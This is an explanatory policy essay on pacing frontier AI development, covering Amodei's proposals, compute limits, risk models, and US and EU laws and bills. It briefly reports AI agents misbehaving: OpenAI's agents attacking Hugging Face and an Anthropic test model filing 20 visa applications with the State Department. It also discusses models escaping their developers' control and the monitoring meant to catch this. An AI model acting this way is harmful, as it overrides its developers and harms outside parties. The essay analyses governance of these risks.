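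Open weights would spread this power more widely but give up control over misuse. A less drastic remedy would be to have an outside body set the criteria for access and hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. For now, a security firm that Anthropic turns down has to ask Anthropic to reconsider, even if the two companies sell competing products.

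## Limiting the speed of development

Keeping a dangerous model away from attackers doesn't slow work on its successor. A company or government worried about the next model can limit the speed of development itself. One option is pacing, which slows capability gains without halting them.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused.

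Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive or hack. He compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

The letter proposed that developers and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. Amodei's objection is strong for experiments, which need a model capable of misbehaving in the relevant ways. It is weaker for institutions, because auditors and governments could have started preparing in 2023 without a better model to study.

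### Amodei's change of mind

By September 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had two reasons to want a slowdown. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he feared could move too fast for people to understand and control the results. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading company should respond to the attack as if its own agents had carried it out.

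He also now had an answer to the question of what to do with the time. Current models give researchers plenty of real misbehaviour to study. If slowing down gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, and researchers spent it on alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading company gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
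2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because agreements between competitors can break the law.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The idea already had support inside the industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that after Amodei's essay, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was considering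 a slowdown.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the think tank IFP assessed the employees' argument. It found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but less understanding of how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still favoured some preparation. A government can accept that conclusion without deciding whether to slow AI, since building the means to slow it has much smaller downsides than using them.

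### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In Part 2 of the essay, published in November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
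- Every leading company accepts embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period limits how soon a much more capable model can help to improve future ones.
- Regulators pace the frontier by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He would still allow some use of AI in AI research, because companies have long used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

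This limit still allows a finished model to be used to help patients. The board in the example could give its model to medical laboratories on the first day, but it would have to wait before using the model to develop the next one. Any medical benefit that depends on the next model would arrive later.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models' capabilities. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that safety and security staff can use the model during the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to commercial pressure.

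Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company said no incident prompted the delay. It says the extra time let it move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that more than 100 further technical staff are moving to safety-related work, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

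Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Postponing one stage of training by six weeks need not delay powerful AI by that much, however, because researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from a model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The waiting periods do more:

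| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

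### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to develop powerful AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safely.

His second reason is stronger against a permanent halt than against a temporary one. A temporary halt would mostly postpone the benefits of AI, and so would the slower development he recommends. His first and third reasons matter more to his argument. If China would overtake the United States during a pause, or if a modest slowdown is enough to make AI safe, a pause looks like a mistake.

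According to Parekh, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, but he hopes pacing will gain a year or two. If American companies slowed down that much and China did not, they would lose their whole lead. His plan therefore depends on an agreement with China or some other way to slow Chinese development, such as the export controls on chips that he also supports.

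### Limits on computing power and risk

The AI Futures Project had already suggested ways for the United States to pace its companies in August, before Amodei's first essay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, present four options and would generally start with the simplest:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their computing power on running models for customers.
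2. Minimum shares of computing power. For example, at least 70% would go to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company publishes.
3. A limit on which models may help with AI research. A company might have to use models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A ceiling on risk, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors judging whether each company stays below it.

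They would choose the second or the third option, but not both. Publication makes the second easier to enforce. Auditors often can't tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, but they can check whether a company has published its work. A company also has less reason to disguise capability research as safety research if its competitors can read it.

The fourth option comes closest to the real goal, since the other three limit things that are only indirectly related to danger. It would reward companies for choosing safer but less efficient designs, and let them advance when they had good evidence of safety. But it also depends most on judgement, and Lifland and colleagues warn that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it.

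A ceiling of 1% a month on the risk of catastrophe is very loose by the standards of other industries. It allows an 11% chance in a year and about 17% over 18 months. If five companies each took an independent 1% risk, the total would be nearly 5% a month. The ceiling would still be a large improvement for someone who expects a 75% chance of disaster over 18 months, which averages about 7% a month.

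By November, the group had come to prefer limits on computing power for now. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other uses, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 19% to serve customers. They suggest capping capability research at 15% and estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year.

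Almost any speed limit would require companies to make verified disclosures of how they use their compute. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could otherwise break the limit on chips nobody monitors. Even Anthropic's 14-day wait is hard to check from outside unless someone can see what the new model is doing. Separating safety research from capability research would still be difficult, because much safety work also improves capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count such mixed work as capability research. That rule is harder to exploit but could discourage some useful safety work.

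### Who gives up the computing power

Giving safety research more computing power leaves less for other uses. Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, and measures the loss in both cases by the services that customers no longer get.

In Gan's reference case, a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Full-speed development takes 18 months, as in Gan's model of pauses, while the company's total computing power doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. A regulator then tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits:

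- Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about 2.1 months' worth.
- No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline stands for a rival who could overtake the company.

If the regulator takes the extra power only from customers, and takes more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Every capability still arrives on its original date. Using the extra power early helps most because knowledge gained in the first months protects people for the rest of the period.

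The two results are more alike than they look. Risk that builds up over time gives a probability of catastrophe of

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period. In the first case, *H* falls from 1.39 to 0.71, and in the second from 0.29 to 0.15. Safety research removes about half of the hazard either way, but half of a very large hazard still leaves a terrible risk.

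Taking power from capability research has a different effect. It gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to state risk. Cutting the research budget slows progress less than one might expect. In Gan's example, the pace depends on the square root of the research share:

pace compared with full speed = √(new research share ÷ 50%)

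Research would run at 55% of full speed under Larsen and Dean's cap of 15%. The August proposal would give 70% to customers and 25% to safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capability research and slow the pace to 32% of full speed.

Whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers alone or also from capability research depends largely on the customers' share once development is complete. The company then no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its computing power. If all of that can serve customers, their share rises from 45% to 95%. They then lose a lot from each month of delay, so the extra safety power should come from customers during development. If the freed chips are unsuitable for customers and their share stays at 45%, they lose little from delay, and capability research should contribute too. In the reference case, the choice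 changes at a final customer share of 63.5%.

Capability research also becomes the better source as the safety programme grows, because customers give up their least valuable uses first and each further cut hurts them more. If the regulator lets customers lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, capability research is the better source whatever happens to the freed chips.

The reference split may understate the case for slowing research. Gan reports that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of such spending, slowing it sacrifices less than limiting customers' use, even if customers could use all the freed chips. The 73% includes more than capability research, but it suggests that some companies could improve safety by slowing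 research, with little loss to customers.

Taking computing power from customers hurts patients now if today's models already help hospitals, but slowing research hurts them more if most cures depend on much stronger AI. Someone who puts the benefits first might therefore prefer to take the computing power from customers, since the stronger models would still arrive on time.

### Committing before the facts are known

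Gan compares two regulators who each set a constant split. One commits in advance, using minimax regret, and the other chooses the best split already knowing how productive safety research is. Across the cases in the model, the first does only slightly worse. This supports the precommitment view, because it suggests that uncertainty about which safety methods work is a weak reason to delay a rule.

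The exception is safety work that also makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots both better behaved and more useful. If safety research speeds up capabilities, the regulator may misjudge the drawbacks of a fixed split and which splits are acceptable. The result also applies only to constant shares. It doesn't show that a regulator should set a permanent limit on capability or risk before learning more.

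The model's probabilities are assumed rather than measured. The starting risk of 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgement, the 25% is an alternative assumption, and Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario. The model's conclusion about the choice between customers and research is more reliable than its estimate of how much the risk falls, because the conclusion is the same at either starting risk. It would still change if safety research worked differently from how Gan assumes.

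### Objections to a market leader setting the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, believes Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, is sincere but should not have this much influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the company's stock market launch. A rule that slows everyone equally can help the leader stay ahead. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

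Karpf objects most strongly to the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy penalties. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have no such power. They may also hope for a much better-paid job at the company they are judging. He thinks they would end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

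METR's work at Anthropic gives some support to both sides. Access did not stop METR from publicly criticising the company's risk report, but METR could not overrule Anthropic's redactions. Karpf wrote before Amodei published his legislative proposals, which would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. These would answer much of the objection about power, but not the one about evaluators' future jobs.

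Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's position at the front for a different reason. Amodei hopes that a successful, careful company will lead others to adopt better practices, but he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging others to copy them does little to justify speeding up the race.

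### Objections on behalf of rivals and patients

Others think any slowdown is a mistake. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's first essay, while the heads of several AI companies supported it. The usual argument is that a country that slows down will lose its lead. In Raschka's comparison of public models, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only 93 days behind, so even the 3.5-to-5-month delay from a compulsory waiting period could be longer than the gap.

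Lifland and colleagues reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. Chinese companies improve their models partly by training them on the outputs of American ones, and the algorithms and models they could steal would also be less advanced. How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. If Chinese companies could keep the same pace without American models, the American lead would shrink by the full length of the delay.

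Slowing development would also harm patients. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, each month of delay across the industry leads to about 260,000 deaths, so a five-month delay would lead to about 1.3 million. Andreessen would consider that decisive. But extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a five-month delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.016 percentage points. Opponents of pacing can still deny that it would lower the chance by even that much, especially if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

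### Calls for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have long warned about superintelligence, think slowing AI development is far from enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers cannot reliably choose the goals that AI systems acquire through training. They expect any superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop its development. If they are right, delaying superintelligence by a year will save nobody unless researchers solve this problem in that time.

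The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for prohibiting work on superintelligence at least until it is shown to be safe and has public support. Pacing lets work continue after a fixed wait unless someone finds a reason to stop it, so a company could obey a 90-day waiting period and still build a dangerous system afterward.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h does not remove the danger if the driver can't see the edge. He calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more generations of models would gain at most 84 days, even if no progress happened during the waits. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

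The comparison with driving assumes that there is an edge and that the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei argues that researchers can learn from each new model, so going more slowly gives them a better chance of seeing the danger in time. If only one company stopped, other developers would keep going. Häggström answers that a company should take any chance to delay a catastrophe, even if it cannot prevent one.

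Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

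## What each approach writes into law

A company's policy binds only that company, while a law can bind every developer at once. A badly designed law also spreads its mistakes to all of them. The laws and proposals on advanced AI differ mainly in how they answer four questions:

- What may a company do if nobody intervenes?
- Who has to prove what?
- What triggers an intervention?
- Who can stop a model?

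As of early December 2026, American federal policy still relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. California and the European Union have binding rules in force, and New York's take effect in January. Congress has not passed any of the main AI safety bills.

### From safety to opportunity

In 2023, the British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits.

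Later hosts changed the emphasis. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on spreading AI's benefits, especially to developing countries.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this emphasis American policy. It recommended removing federal rules that hinder AI and limiting some federal funding for states whose AI laws might make the money less effective. But it also recommended that the government test leading models for national security risks, and that research institutions with federal funding use only suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and customers. Someone who puts the benefits first can easily support DNA screening, because it makes biological weapons harder to build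 and doesn't delay any model.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade Congress or win in court. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined the AI company xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

### A voluntary review with power behind it

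The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, set up a review of new models before release. It works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of hacking ability, which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
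3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that defenders can prepare.

Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking would not meet it, at least as the order is worded.

The government finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), 28 organisations asked the president to release it, warning that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group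 Public Citizen, so groups that disagree about how much to regulate AI can still agree that the rules should be public.

In practice, the government has more power over releases than the June order suggests. Within two weeks of the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled the models (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

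Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers. Officials can use this system to stop a dangerous model quickly. But a company can't tell in advance what it has to prove, and officials could block a safe model for political reasons or approve a dangerous one as a favour.

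### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release;
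- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it but considered it only "a start", and that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

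Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor in December and release its next model before the auditor had reported.

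The administration has been firmer about incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. The task force that oversees the Accord responded that all AI companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

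The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it until mid-February 2027, or 120 days, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

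SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and makes the promises in it enforceable. If a company weakens its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state cannot block a model, but it can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, and the bad publicity may matter more than the penalty.

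New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature first passed a stricter version that prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, so the final law focuses much more on disclosure than on limiting risk.

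### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce them |
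| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

A company doesn't need a licence before releasing a model. But the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model, demand stronger safeguards, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

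The Act therefore gives regulators much more power than SB 53 does, though the company still makes the first judgement about whether its model is safe enough. The Commission can't order a company to stop releasing a model outside Europe, so withdrawing it from Europe won't protect Europeans if someone elsewhere uses it to start an epidemic.

### Three bills before Congress

The main federal proposal has changed a great deal since June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the proposal in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were working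 in September on a separate draft that would override state AI laws but let the government block unsafe models.

By 4 December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

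- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to evaluate models. It sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent evaluators, but a company would need the government's approval before each release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards.

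The SAFE AI Act is also the only one that directly covers pacing. The regulator could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they put into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

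Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI may be able to improve itself fully in 2027, so the limits on automated research might take effect too late.

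Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control after the November elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard but will not end the differences between state laws.

### Anthropic's draft

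In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft specifies in advance when the government may block a model, as the precommitment view does, but it also makes blocking difficult, as the benefits-first view does.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model under the bill, and it would have to persuade a federal court. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

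Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises several parts of the draft. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, the model's users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm to the public if the model stayed available.

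Evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. The companies they judge could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but a careless evaluator might miss the risk.

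The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, and the Commerce Department could not replace them with its own safety standards. If the risks changed, Congress would have to pass another law.

The argument for involving a court is reasonable. After the export controls in June, Anthropic had reason to fear that officials would block its models without publishing a standard or proving their case. A judge could protect companies and their customers from this. But a law can provide that protection without requiring a catastrophe to be imminent. For example, it could let the government block a model at once and give the company a quick appeal.

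Hashim also finds some parts better than the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, including the rules on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the provisions on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The month after the leak, Amodei proposed letting the government block any release that posed an unacceptable risk, a much lower bar than imminent catastrophe.

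### The four questions

| Law or proposal | Default | Who must prove what | What triggers intervention | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order and Accord (voluntary) | The company may release | Nobody, on paper | The administration's judgement | Nobody, on paper; in practice, the administration through export controls |
| SB 53 (in force) and RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The company may release if it publishes the required documents | The state must prove that the company broke its duties | Missing or false documents, a broken framework, an unreported incident | Only the company |
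| EU AI Act (in force) | The company may release if it manages systemic risk | The company must document how it does so | A breach of duty, or serious concern about systemic risk | The European Commission, within the EU |
| Anthropic's draft (being revised) | The company may release | The Commerce Department must prove imminent catastrophic risk | That proof | A federal court |
| FRONTIER Act (not passed) | The company may release unless the government blocks the model | Independent evaluators assess the model | A finding that the model is dangerous | The federal government |
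| MONITOR Act (not passed) | The company may not release without approval | The company must satisfy the regulator | Every planned release | The federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The company may not use or release the model before government tests | The model must meet federal standards | A failed standard, or a risk that seems unacceptable | The Commerce Secretary |

### One model under each regime

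The board's model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and its filters are unproven. Suppose the government knows of no particular person who plans to misuse the model.

Under the June order, the model might not qualify for review because its dangerous skill is in biology. If the company had signed the Accord, an auditor would eventually check its controls, but the directors could release the model first. An official who heard about it might impose export controls, as happened to Anthropic. If no official stepped in, patients would benefit immediately, and the first intervention might come after an attack.

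In California, the board would have to follow its own framework. If the framework required reliable filters, releasing the model would break the law. The directors could rewrite the framework to accept the present filters, and the state could not stop them, although journalists and investors would see the change. New York's law will leave the decision with the company too.

In the EU, the company would have to assess the risk and add safeguards before release. If it had signed the Code of Practice, it would also have to restrict or withhold the model until the risk met the company's own criteria. If the board set loose criteria and released the model, the Commission could intervene. But the Commission would first have to learn about the problem, and an investigation might take longer than an attacker needs to misuse the model.

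Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release. The danger is foreseeable and involves a biological weapon, but without a known attacker the Commerce Department would struggle to prove that it is imminent. The court would also have to consider the patients who would lose access. By the time police discovered a plot, the attacker might already have the instructions.

The FRONTIER Act would let the government act on the evaluators' findings, but the evaluators in this case don't know whether the filters are good enough. Officials would have no binding safety standard to apply, so they could decide either way. Under the MONITOR Act, the same uncertainty would be a reason to hold the model back, because the company needs approval. A regulator could approve the model for a few laboratories first, if the final law allowed conditions.

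Under the SAFE AI Act, the company could not use the model, even internally, until government evaluators had tested it. This would also help guard against a model escaping during internal work, a danger the other proposals may miss. But if the evaluators were slow or the standards were badly written, the company might have to leave a safe, useful model idle for months.

### The lawsuit seeking a halt

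On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The case is still at an early stage.

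If the plaintiffs won, a judge could stop development without waiting for Congress. The board's model is already finished, but its successor might never be built. A court is poorly placed to decide how long the halt should last or which medical research should continue, because it rules on the case before it and cannot easily adjust the rules as evidence changes. Anthropic's draft was written to prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so it might have barred a state court from ordering such a halt.

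### Cost-benefit review

If Congress lets an agency write safety standards, the standards may also have to pass a cost-benefit review. Under a 1993 executive order, federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of important new regulations, and the White House reviews the results. The review doesn't cover statutes, so a risk limit that Congress wrote into law itself would not be subject to it.

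Phillips-Robins describes two opposite mistakes agencies can make. They can take an action for some other purpose without considering whether it makes a catastrophe more likely, or they can reject a precaution because nobody can supply definite evidence about an event that has never happened. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to treat a small, uncertain risk of disaster as zero. When he wrote in 2022, nobody had published a cost-benefit assessment of regulating dangerous AI.

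The same method can also justify very strict rules. Suppose a regulation would cost companies $5 billion a year. It would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1 million Americans by 1 in 1,000, but it would also delay treatments and lead to 1,000 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the result depends on what the agency counts:

| What the agency counts | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Result |
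|---|---|---|---|
| Costs to companies, with the attack treated as impossible | $0 | $5 billion | Reject |
| The attack as well | $10 billion | $5 billion | Adopt |
| Deaths from delayed treatments as well | $10 billion | $15 billion | Reject |
| A fall of 1 in 100,000 in the yearly chance of extinction as well | $43 billion | $15 billion | Adopt |

The last row includes only the 330 million people in the United States. An official could get the answer they wanted by choosing what to leave out.

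The discount rate matters too. In January 2025, Trump ordered a return to White House guidance from 2003, which uses rates of 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, a life saved in 50 years counts for about 3% of a life saved now, while it counted for 37% at the 2% rate in the 2023 guidance. The higher rate hardly affects the case for precautions against a danger expected next year, but it makes precautions against a distant one much harder to justify.

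Phillips-Robins would keep cost-benefit analysis, but he wants agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field and not to ignore a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary level. The reports would help with the first mistake, because the review normally begins only after an agency has proposed a regulation, and an agency that never thinks about biological weapons will not propose a rule against them.

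### The price of each mistake

When tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof usually decides what happens. In the board's original calculation, the break-even chance of an attack was 1 in 500. A court that blocked the model only if an attack was more likely than not would allow a risk up to 250 times the break-even level. For example, it would permit a release with a 10% chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, which amounts to 1 million expected deaths.

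Now suppose the company needs a licence and must prove that the chance is below 1 in 1 million, which is 2,000 times stricter than the break-even level. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, refusing the licence prevents 100 expected deaths, but 20,000 patients die who would have lived.

A law can reduce the harm from both mistakes by requiring stronger evidence for longer blocks. If a month's delay leads to 500 deaths, a one-month block is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 1 in 20,000. The regulator could therefore block a model for a month on fairly weak evidence, test the filters, and then either release the model or justify a longer block to a court. The emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act could work this way if Congress gave them a time limit. A temporary block would not help if the weights were already public, so the regulator would need to see the most dangerous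 models before release.
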